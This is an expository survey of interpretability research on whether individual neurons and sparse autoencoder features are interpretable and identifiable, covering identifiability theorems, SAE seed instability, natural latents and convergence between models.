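Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because single neurons seemed uninterpretable. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce some of the original evidence for this view, now thinks it was mostly a mistake and that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly.

Part of the case comes from InceptionV1, an early image network that convinced many researchers that neurons are polysemantic. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Neurons were also interpretable in versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the larger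 ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. If superposition explained polysemanticity, the small networks should have combined cars with unrelated things. Neurons evidently split into more specific ones as the network grows, as SAE features do when the dictionary grows.

Cammarata's evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. Some apparently unrelated jobs have a common history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

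*Media Monitor* (2026), a press digest by Newsroom America, summarises the objections that MIT Technology Review collected that October. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and thought the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

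Measurements that two groups published in November somewhat weaken Potts's first complaint. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in a different Qwen model. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy because random text will seldom be about the right subject. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with activations predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. They acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

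*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what a neuron does to the output as well as what activates it. Each neuron studied adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the model's activation, and that vector can be interpreted by the words it makes more likely. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the fourth Gospel. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, though it looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different inputs, so this result doesn't establish that each neuron has one meaning.

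Both sides' examples depend on what counts as one concept. On Cammarata's account, the neuron for cats and cars is readable because both contain a V shape, and the neuron for the hacking tool and the Gospel is readable because both involve a John. These explanations are plausible, but any two things have something in common, so a determined reader could find one concept to fit almost any neuron. Predictions such as those of Tigges and colleagues are better evidence than a convincing description, because a forced explanation should fail to predict when the neuron fires next.

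Even if every neuron were interpretable, there might be too many to read. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At a minute each, reading descriptions of 286,000 neurons would take over two working years.

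Explaining a single behaviour takes far fewer neurons than explaining the whole model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the neurons that cause a particular output, and find that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). So an SAE may add little when explaining one answer. Hilton's objection is harder to meet, because explaining the whole model would mean covering all the neurons and how they interact.

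Researchers have also begun to test neurons on the kind of practical task that SAEs did badly on. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons for detecting harmful text without labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. They were about as good as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model, a task in which nobody can specify in advance what to look for.

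## Whether the data determine the concepts

A network's neurons are fixed once its training ends, so two researchers who study them are studying the same things. But two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries of features, even if they differed only in their random initialization. Perhaps the activations don't determine a single set of concepts, or perhaps they do and training fails to find it.

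Whether the data determine the concepts is, in statistical terms, a question of identifiability. Latent variables are identifiable if the data and some stated assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the concepts or measuring one of them on a different scale.

### Rotated concepts

Suppose two independent latent variables, "striped" and "bright", generate a layer's activations, each adding its own direction in some amount. Both are Gaussian, meaning that their values follow a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Now replace them with two mixtures:

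*u* = (striped + bright) / √2

*v* = (bright − striped) / √2

The mixtures are also independent and Gaussian with variance 1. On a graph, the original pair forms a round cloud of points, and switching to *u* and *v* rotates it by 45 degrees. A round cloud looks the same after any rotation, so any other angle would work too. Rotating the two directions to match leaves every activation unchanged, so no amount of data can determine whether the concepts are "striped" and "bright" or two mixtures of them.

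Other distributions usually do have a preferred angle. If each variable is either 1 or −1, with equal probability, the points form the four corners of a square. Turning the square through 45 degrees puts the corners at 1.41 and −1.41 on each axis. The new variables are still uncorrelated, but whenever one is 1.41 or −1.41 the other is 0, so anyone who assumes that concepts are independent can reject them. Comon proved in 1994 that, for linear mixtures in general, assuming independence determines the original variables up to their order and signs, provided that at most one of them is Gaussian.

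Sparsity can also determine the angle. If "striped" and "bright" are usually zero and never active together, the activations lie on two lines through the origin, and those lines give the concepts' directions. When up to *s* concepts can be active at once, the usual condition is that any 2*s* directions must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Two different descriptions of the same activation, each using at most *s* concepts, would differ by a combination of at most 2*s* directions that cancels out to zero, which linear independence rules out.

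The toy layer fails this condition because it has only two numbers, so any three directions in it are linearly dependent. That is why a zebra could be either 1 horse plus 2 striped or 1.4 horse plus 0.4 shirt. In a layer with 768 numbers, almost any dictionary of directions would satisfy the condition with up to 384 active concepts, and SAEs typically use far fewer.

The data must also contain enough different combinations of concepts. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, cite a theorem that guarantees a unique dictionary from a suitable set of

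*k* × (number of ways to choose *k* features out of *d*)²

examples, where *d* is the size of the dictionary and *k* the number of features active at once. For 16,384 features with 64 active, that is about 10³⁶³ examples, which nobody will ever have. Fortunately the formula gives a sufficient number, not a necessary one. In a small artificial test with 16 features and three active, it asks for 940,800 examples, but a TopK SAE recovered the true directions almost perfectly from 50,000.

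### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The best-known negative result comes from Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled if changing one underlying factor, such as the colour of an object, changes only one of its variables. The theorem concerns two or more latent variables *z*₁, …, *z*_d that are independent, so that their joint density is the product

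*p*(*z*) = *p*(*z*₁) × … × *p*(*z*_d)

It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f*, from the possible values of *z* onto themselves, with two properties:

- *f*(*z*) has exactly the same distribution as *z*.
- Every component of *f*(*z*) depends on every component of *z*. Formally, all the partial derivatives ∂*f*ᵢ/∂*z*ⱼ are nonzero almost everywhere.

So for any model that generates the data from *z*, another model generates the same data from the thoroughly mixed variables *f*(*z*). A method that uses only the data can't distinguish the two models, and whatever representation it returns is entangled with respect to at least one of *z* and *f*(*z*).

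This result covers non-Gaussian variables too, but it is consistent with Comon's theorem, which assumes that the activations are a linear mixture of the concepts. Here *f* need not be linear. Suppose "striped" and "bright" are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. One can convert each to a Gaussian variable by stretching its scale, rotate the pair, and then undo the stretching. A photograph with 0.84 for "striped" and 0.5 for "bright" becomes (1, 0) on the Gaussian scale, then (0.71, −0.71) after a rotation of 45 degrees, and finally (0.76, 0.24). The new variables are also independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both of the old ones.

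Locatello and colleagues note that their theorem rules out only a method that works for every possible way of generating data. Real data may have structure that a method can exploit, but the method must prefer some solutions to others, and that preference must suit the data. Their proof also covers only independent latent variables, although they expect a similar result for dependent ones. It applies to methods that receive nothing but the observations, so extra information, such as each picture's class, may change the conclusion.

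Experiments by Locatello et al. (2019) suggest that the methods of the time lacked a suitable preference for representations that separate the true factors in the data. They trained more than 12,000 networks on seven collections of simple images whose true factors were known, using six methods for learning disentangled representations. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the networks separated the factors. The method and the strength of its main setting together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed, which determines a network's random starting values.

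Picking out the good networks also required labels. Scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify them. Settings that did best on one collection by one measure matched or beat a randomly chosen network only 55% of the time on a different collection and a different measure. People who can train networks without labels may therefore still need labels to choose among the results.

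### Concepts and how they mix

Squires and Ravikumar provide a general way to work out which assumptions are enough. In their framework, a model has two parts: a distribution that says how often each combination of concepts occurs, and a mixing process that turns concepts into activations. The mixing may be partly random. Different pairs of these parts can produce the same activations, as their simplest example shows. Suppose an activation can only be high or low, and compare two explanations of it in terms of stripes:

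| | Noisy mixing | Exact mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs that have stripes | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Striped photographs with a high activation | 2/3 | all |
| Plain photographs with a high activation | none | none |
| All photographs with a high activation | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Photographs with a low activation that have stripes | 1/2 | none |

Half the activations are high under both noisy mixing and exact mixing, so the data fit the two explanations equally well. But if an activation is low, the photograph is as likely as not to have stripes under noisy mixing, while under exact mixing it certainly has none. Under noisy mixing, the variation in activations comes from the way the network registers the photographs, whereas under exact mixing it comes from the photographs themselves.

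Their main result, the intersection theorem, covers cases where the mixing is exact or where both models add the same kind of noise. If two such models produce the same activations, some function translates the concepts of one into the concepts of the other. That function has to pass two tests. It must turn an allowed distribution of concepts into another allowed distribution, and an allowed mixing process must be able to compensate for it. If only harmless changes pass both tests, the concepts are identifiable. The table applies this to the cases above:

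| Assumptions about the concepts | Assumptions about the mixing | Changes that can pass both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with variance 1 | Exact and one-to-one | Infinitely many, including nonlinear ones |
| Independent, with variance 1 | Also linear | Rotations and reflections |
| Also at most one Gaussian | Also linear | Reordering and changes of sign |
| At most *s* active at once, in all combinations | Linear, with any 2*s* directions linearly independent | Reordering and rescaling |

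SAEs come closest to the last row. They assume sparse concepts and linear mixing, but the usual training doesn't require every set of 2*s* directions to be linearly independent. Squires and Ravikumar note that SAEs therefore lack the guarantee, though one can check a dictionary after training it. The guarantee also assumes that the activations are sparse linear mixtures. If they aren't, even a dictionary that passes the check may not be the right one.

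Like Eisenstat's theorem about condensations, these results replace a choice of concepts with a choice of assumptions. This is progress because an assumption such as "few concepts are active at once" is much easier to state than a list of concepts. But someone still has to judge whether the assumption is true of a given network.

### Comparing classes

More varied data can replace some of the assumptions. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, allow almost any smooth one-to-one mixing, linear or not, but assume that each example has a class label. They start from the idea that people learn concepts by comparison. Suppose sharks are ocean-dwelling predators with sleek bodies, and turtles are ocean-dwelling animals with shells. Comparing the two classes separates "predator" and "sleek body" from "shell" and "ocean-dwelling". It doesn't separate "predator"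 from "sleek body", because sharks have both and turtles have neither.

To separate every concept that depends on class, the classes must be diverse enough. For each concept, there must be a class that has it and a group of other classes that lack it but between them have all the remaining concepts. Take "striped", "four-legged" and "ocean-dwelling", and the classes zebra, horse, shark and clownfish:

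| Concept | A class that has it | Classes that lack it but cover the other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | Zebra | Horse, shark |
| Four-legged | Horse | Clownfish |
| Ocean-dwelling | Shark | Zebra |

Under this condition and some technical ones, the data determine each concept except for its scale and its position in the list. For example, the concepts must be independent of one another within each class, and the method must favor models with few links between classes and concepts. Without further assumptions, the data determine concepts that don't depend on class, such as lighting, only as a group.

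The guarantee holds for the concepts that meet the condition even if others don't, which matters because many won't. Zheng and colleagues give the example of dog breeds that all bark and are all furry, so comparing the breeds can't separate barking from furriness. On photographs of clothing, their method found variables that look like sleeve length and shoulder width for pullovers, but on photographs of faces some concepts stayed entangled.

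Where this works, it reduces human labelling, because giving each picture a class label is much less work than labelling every concept, and many collections already have class labels. Text from the web doesn't come sorted into classes, so the result is less useful for language models.

### Retraining with a different seed

The theorems don't settle what happens with real networks, but training the same SAE again tests this directly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. Because an SAE's features come in no particular order, they used an algorithm to match the two sets one-to-one and maximize the average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical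 and 0 if they are perpendicular.

A feature counted as shared if its decoder direction and its encoder weights both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This isn't a strict test, since it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Even so, only 42% of about 32,000 features were shared on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and only 30% of about 131,000 on the much larger Llama 3 8B.

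Training more SAEs reduced the share of unshared features only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on the small model, about 35% of the features in a typical one still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A feature's readability is therefore no sign that another run would find it, and any single run misses some readable features.

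Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model truly uses. They also found that larger dictionaries agreed less with one another, so scale alone seems unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of changing the dictionary size instead. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones).

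The paper introduces a test for completeness called stitching, which adds a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller SAE was missing something. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice, so the feature should replace its nearest relatives instead of joining them. In a comparison of two SAEs trained on GPT-2, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 features had no close counterpart among the smaller one's 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE was noticeably worse at reconstructing activations where this feature was active. The smaller SAE had therefore left out some concepts as well as merging others.

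Large dictionaries have the opposite fault, since the sparsity term favours combined features such as "blue square". Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions in the first one's dictionary. The meta-SAE described 49,152 features with 2,304 entries, using about four for each. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

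This is decent evidence that many features in large dictionaries aren't atomic, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a large part of the "Einstein" feature may be specific to Einstein. The breakdown also doesn't show that GPT-2 itself builds Einstein out of those parts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and suggest trying dictionaries of several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task.

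### No true set, or a poor search

Later researchers have found more agreement between runs. Song and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This conflicts less with the 42% than it seems to, because an average can be high while many features fall below a cut-off, and because Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results.

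However, a method can be consistent without finding concepts. Principal component analysis, for example, returns the same directions every time it runs on the same data, whether or not they correspond to anything meaningful. Among SAEs, the more consistent type can also be worse at reconstructing activations. Paulo and Belrose found that older SAEs with a sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found the same on GPT-2, but the older type reconstructed the activations less well, with an FVE of 0.83 against 0.89 for TopK. Song and colleagues instead found TopK more consistent, perhaps partly because many features in their SAEs of the older type were almost never active, which lowered the average consistency.

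As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any features recurred from run to run, although a language model could still write high-scoring descriptions of the features. With the trained GPT-2, many features recurred. These features therefore seem to reflect something GPT-2 has learned, even if they don't match its concepts one for one.

The same team measured how often each feature reappeared across 96 runs. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. Removing the unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The difference in number makes the comparison fair, because the unstable features were active less often. The descriptions of unstable features were also more likely to concern spelling and punctuation than meaning.

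Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features come from the rotation problem. The individual directions changed from run to run, but together they filled much the same region of activation space. The team reproduced this with artificial 32-dimensional activations built from 100 directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 nearly every time, but a typical feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. In such cases, the data determine the plane but not the directions within it, so the right unit may be the plane itself, as in HU-MCD. The team stresses that this is a possible mechanism and may not explain every unstable feature.

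Spare capacity can also produce several valid answers. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial tests, an SAE had 160 features for 80 true concepts. Its features matched the true concepts well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between two runs was only 0.77 because each run used its extra features differently.

There is also clear evidence that a search can miss concepts even when the data are sufficient to find them. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial activations of 768 numbers, with about 60 concepts active at a time, well within the limit of 384. The directions that a TopK SAE learned had an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones when there were 3,072 equally common concepts, but only 0.18 when there were 12,288. The paper's own method, ConSDL, recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 versions of the test, so the data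 did contain enough information to find them.

ConSDL has no encoder. An ordinary encoder estimates all the strengths in one quick step, and training then adjusts the directions to suit those estimates, errors included. ConSDL repeats a slower cycle:

1. Hold the directions fixed and search for the best sparse set of strengths for each activation separately.
2. Adjust the strengths of the chosen features without the sparsity penalty, which had made them too small.
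3. Hold the strengths fixed and improve the directions, with a penalty on features that are active together and point almost the same way.

On four real networks, the directions ConSDL found in different runs had an average similarity of 0.84, compared with about 0.71 for six kinds of SAE. The average correlation between the strengths was 0.78, compared with about 0.57 for the SAEs. The best SAE came close to ConSDL on directions but not on strengths. The usual encoder therefore causes part of the disagreement between runs.

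A more thorough search can also miss the true concepts. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose concepts, like real ones, are correlated and form hierarchies. One type of SAE with a more flexible encoder improved its reconstructions by exploiting the interference between concepts, without learning the true concepts. Choi and colleagues' artificial concepts occurred independently, so their near-perfect recovery may not carry over to more realistic data.

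ConSDL doesn't settle how finely to divide the concepts either. With a dictionary four times as large, six features for things such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies replaced its single feature for golden retrievers. More training doesn't remove all the disagreement, at least for TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Current training misses concepts that the data determine, especially rare ones. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the average similarity between runs was 0.96 for the most common features and 0.51 for the rarest. But even a perfect search would not settle how detailed the concepts should be, and probably not which directions to use within some planes. A preference for sparsity narrows these choices but does not always settle them, and further training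 on the same activations cannot settle the rest.

A name therefore belongs to a feature in one particular dictionary, though names for features that recur can probably be reused. When Song and colleagues had a language model compare the descriptions of matched features, it rated the most similar pairs 8.3 out of 10 for similarity of meaning and the least similar pairs 1.7. But similar directions may have different effects on a network, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also comparing what happens when each feature is switched off. It leaves open whether features that pass this test keep their names.

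One could train several SAEs and label only the features that recur across them. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries from such features with almost no loss in reconstruction. Labelling only these features would save work and exclude many that arise by chance in a single run, but it would also tend to discard rare concepts.

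## Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

If a network and a person group things in the same way, the person only needs to find out which direction in the network corresponds to a concept they already have, such as "striped", and a few examples may be enough. If the network groups things in a way that no person does, someone has to learn a new concept, which is much harder. Automatic discovery can therefore save more human work when different learners arrive at the same concepts.

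*Natural Latents*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, gives a reason to hope that different learners arrive at the same concepts. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before hearing it, presumably in much the same way as the adults around them. But two learners can make identical predictions with different concepts, as with the rotated versions of "striped" and "bright". Wentworth and Lorell ask when one learner can be certain that its concepts will translate into another's.

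### Natural latents

Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They agree on the probability of every combination of observations but explain the observations with different latent variables. Alice wants a variable Λ that anyone could work out from Bob's variable, whichever one he uses. Λ has to meet two conditions.

*Mediation* means that Λ accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other. Once you know Λ, the two parts are independent:

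P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

*Redundancy* means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In terms of entropy, no uncertainty about Λ remains after seeing one part:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container very nearly qualifies. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact motions of the molecules in two small regions some distance apart. Each region contains so many molecules that you can estimate the temperature precisely from either one, which makes temperature redundant. Collisions scramble everything else, so once you know the temperature, learning the motions in one region gives you practically no further information about those in the other, which makes temperature a mediator too.

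Many variables meet only one of the two conditions. "Hotter than 20°C" is redundant unless the temperature is very close to 20°C, but it isn't a mediator, because the regions also share the exact temperature. A complete record of the motions in the first region is a mediator, but nobody could work it out from the second region.

The main theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ is a mediator, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and Λ′ is redundant, meaning that you can calculate it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Given Λ, the two calculations are independent. But they always give the same answer, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies. So once you know Λ, only one value of Λ′ is possible.

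The two conditions are sufficient for translation. By assumption, Bob's variable fully explains how X₁ and X₂ are related, so it is a mediator. Alice's natural latent is redundant, so Bob's variable determines it. If Bob's variable is also natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in how their values are labeled, like Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The conditions are also necessary. Bob may use any mediator, including X₁ itself, since someone who knows X₁ has nothing more to learn from it about X₂. He may equally use X₂, so Alice's variable is guaranteed to translate only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own, which is the redundancy condition. This half of the result is weaker than it sounds, because hardly anyone would use a complete record of molecular motions as a concept. Concepts that aren't natural latents may often translate well, but without a guarantee.

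The theory of condensation covers the more general case in which several latent variables each account for part of what the observations share.

### How much error the theorem allows

Real variables seldom meet the conditions exactly. Let ε₁ be the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share once you know Λ, and let ε₂ be the most uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing one part. Then knowing Λ leaves at most

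ε₁ + 2ε₂

bits of uncertainty about Λ′.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether most of the tosses were heads, then does the same with another 1,000. The bias is an exact mediator, because the tosses are independent once you know it, so ε₁ is 0. The majority result is nearly redundant, because the two batches almost always have the same majority. On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, mostly because of coins close to fair. By the theorem, knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with 1 bit beforehand. A more careful proof halves this bound to 0.058 bits.

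The majority result isn't a natural latent, because it accounts for only about one of the nearly four bits of information that the two batches share. The bias is a better candidate, but it has to be rounded, since no number of tosses reveals it exactly. With fine rounding, one batch isn't enough to recover the value, while coarse rounding leaves the batches correlated even when the rounded value is known. So even this simple example has no exact natural latent.

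### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem lets mediation and redundancy hold approximately, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the two parts. That assumption fails for a doctor and a network that grades X-rays. The network may not make predictions about the parts of the image at all, since it can grade an X-ray without modelling how one half relates to the other.

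Two networks can also give the same outputs and still differ inside. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study networks in which each layer just multiplies its input by a matrix, or table of weights. Multiplying one layer's output by an invertible matrix and undoing this in the next layer changes the activations but not the final answer, so almost all of the equally accurate networks differ inside. Yet Ziyin and Chuang prove, using a standard approximation of how training works, that training produces networks whose layers all match except for rotation and scaling, even if the networks differ in size and receive differently transformed versions of the data. In this model, the match comes from a side effect of training and not from the need to predict well. It is also fragile. For example, it breaks down if the size of the prediction errors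 depends on the input.

Alice and Bob must also divide the observations in the same way and, as with condensation, the theory doesn't determine how. If they divided the gas into single molecules instead of regions, temperature would no longer be redundant, because the speed of one molecule is weak evidence of the temperature.

Finally, there may be no natural latent to find. An exact one exists only if you can calculate some fact from either part of the data alone, and the parts are independent once you know that fact. The heights of fathers and sons, for example, have no exact natural latent. They are correlated, but you can't learn anything for certain about one from the other. Genes and upbringing explain the correlation, but you can't calculate them from one person's height.

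"Temperature" meets these requirements almost perfectly as long as the gas is in equilibrium. In a room with a heater at one end, a single temperature doesn't describe every region.

"Tree" meets the conditions for a natural latent fairly well. The bark or the leaves alone are usually enough to identify something as a tree, but they have more in common than that, since an oak has both oak bark and oak leaves. Adding the species to the latent variable helps, because someone who knows trees can tell the species from either part. Adding last month's drought doesn't help if it shows only in the leaves. So "oak" is roughly a natural latent, and learners who have seen many oaks will probably share it, though they may still disagree about whether bamboo is a tree.

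"Justice" is a poor candidate for a concept that different learners will share. Suppose the two parts are the evidence at a trial and the sentence. Neither is enough by itself to tell whether the outcome was just, because that depends on whether the sentence fits the evidence. Two people can also agree about every fact of the case, and about what will happen next, and still disagree about whether the sentence was just. What a particular community *calls* just is a better candidate, because if its members mostly agree, one member's judgements are a good guide to another's. A language model could learn from text how the community uses the word, but that may not settle what is just.

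### Whether networks converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". They suggested three causes: the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work for all of them; larger networks are better at finding the best representation; and training favours simple solutions.

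Their main test compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the 10 others that the vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with the language model, and counted the overlap:

agreement = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours) / 10

Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16. On average, fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the same, although chance would give only 0.1. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

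Later researchers have mostly narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some popular measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks even when the representations are unrelated. Wider layers raise the scores by chance, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure based on shared neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close together, but not on the distances between them.

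This agreement extends beyond close neighbours. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) joined all the items with the shortest possible set of links and compared the links across 204 pairs of models. More capable models generally shared more links, but the lengths of the links matched much less closely. When the scoring was changed so that a 10% difference in length cut the credit for a shared link by about 60%, the scores fell to 35% of their original level for these links and 39% for neighbours.

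A more serious objection is that the nearest of only 1,024 pictures may not be very similar. In a small collection, the closest match for a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so both models match the same pair. In a large one, the vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the collection to 15 million items, and agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the test isn't impossibly strict. When agreement was measured over the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, it stayed stable between vision and language as the collection grew.

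The best explanation of the earlier results seems to be that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. The links that You and colleagues found don't contradict this, because they come from the same 1,024 items. More detailed captions helped in another of Koepke and colleagues' tests, but only up to about 100–250 words. The trend has also weakened. Recent language models that do better on reasoning tests are mostly less similar to vision models than the old trend would have predicted, and none are more similar.

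Models that all work with text agree much more closely. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between models that turn a passage of text into a single vector. Their method learns from a separate collection of vectors for each model, with no passage represented in both. It is trained to produce translations that resemble the other model's vectors, preserve the similarities between passages, and return each vector to its starting point when translated back. Out of 8,192 candidates, the correct vector was the closest to the translated one between 82% and 100% of the time. For a few pairs of models, the vectors matched almost perfectly even without translation. For others, translation raised accuracy from about zero to 99%. Results on medical records, which differed from the training text, ranged from 1% for one pair to 100% for others.

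If this kind of translation also works for individual concepts, people could name the concepts in one model and carry the names over to another without labelling examples again. Translating whole passages correctly doesn't show that this would work, however, because it doesn't require the models to have the same individual concepts.

### The same information in different units

Suppose one network has a neuron for "striped" and a neuron for "bright", while another has two neurons that mix those features, rotated by 45 degrees from the first pair. You can calculate either network's activations exactly from the other's, so they contain the same information. But no neuron in one network matches a neuron in the other, and the strongest correlation is 0.71. Rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so comparing neighbours or distances can't detect the difference. High scores on those tests are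 evidence that two networks contain similar information, but not that their individual neurons match.

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculated how much the mixing of features within neurons can lower a similarity score based on matching neurons one to one. If a neuron mixes *n* independent features equally, its correlation with a neuron that represents only one of them is 1/√*n*, or 0.58 for three features. They then tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could recover the shared features. In small artificial networks that differed only in their random starting values, matching SAE features instead of neurons raised the score for networks with 16 or 32 neurons but lowered it for those with eight. With two kinds of image classifier, it raised the score in the deep layers of both but in the middle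 layer of only one.

So some networks probably share more features than a comparison of their neurons would show. But the researchers acknowledge that an SAE might construct new features instead of revealing existing ones. Two SAEs trained on the same network can also disagree, which makes a low score hard to interpret.

### Agreement between networks and people

Some of the clearest agreement between networks and people concerns colour. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in photographs, and separately by how language models represent their names. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colours, although the language models had learned only from text.

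Longon and colleagues compared two image classifiers with human brains by using them to predict activity in the visual areas of people looking at photographs. Replacing the classifiers' neurons with SAE features improved the predictions by 13.9% for one classifier and 3.5% for the other. The predictions could combine the features in any proportions, so this is evidence that the classifiers and brains share information, but not that they share individual units.

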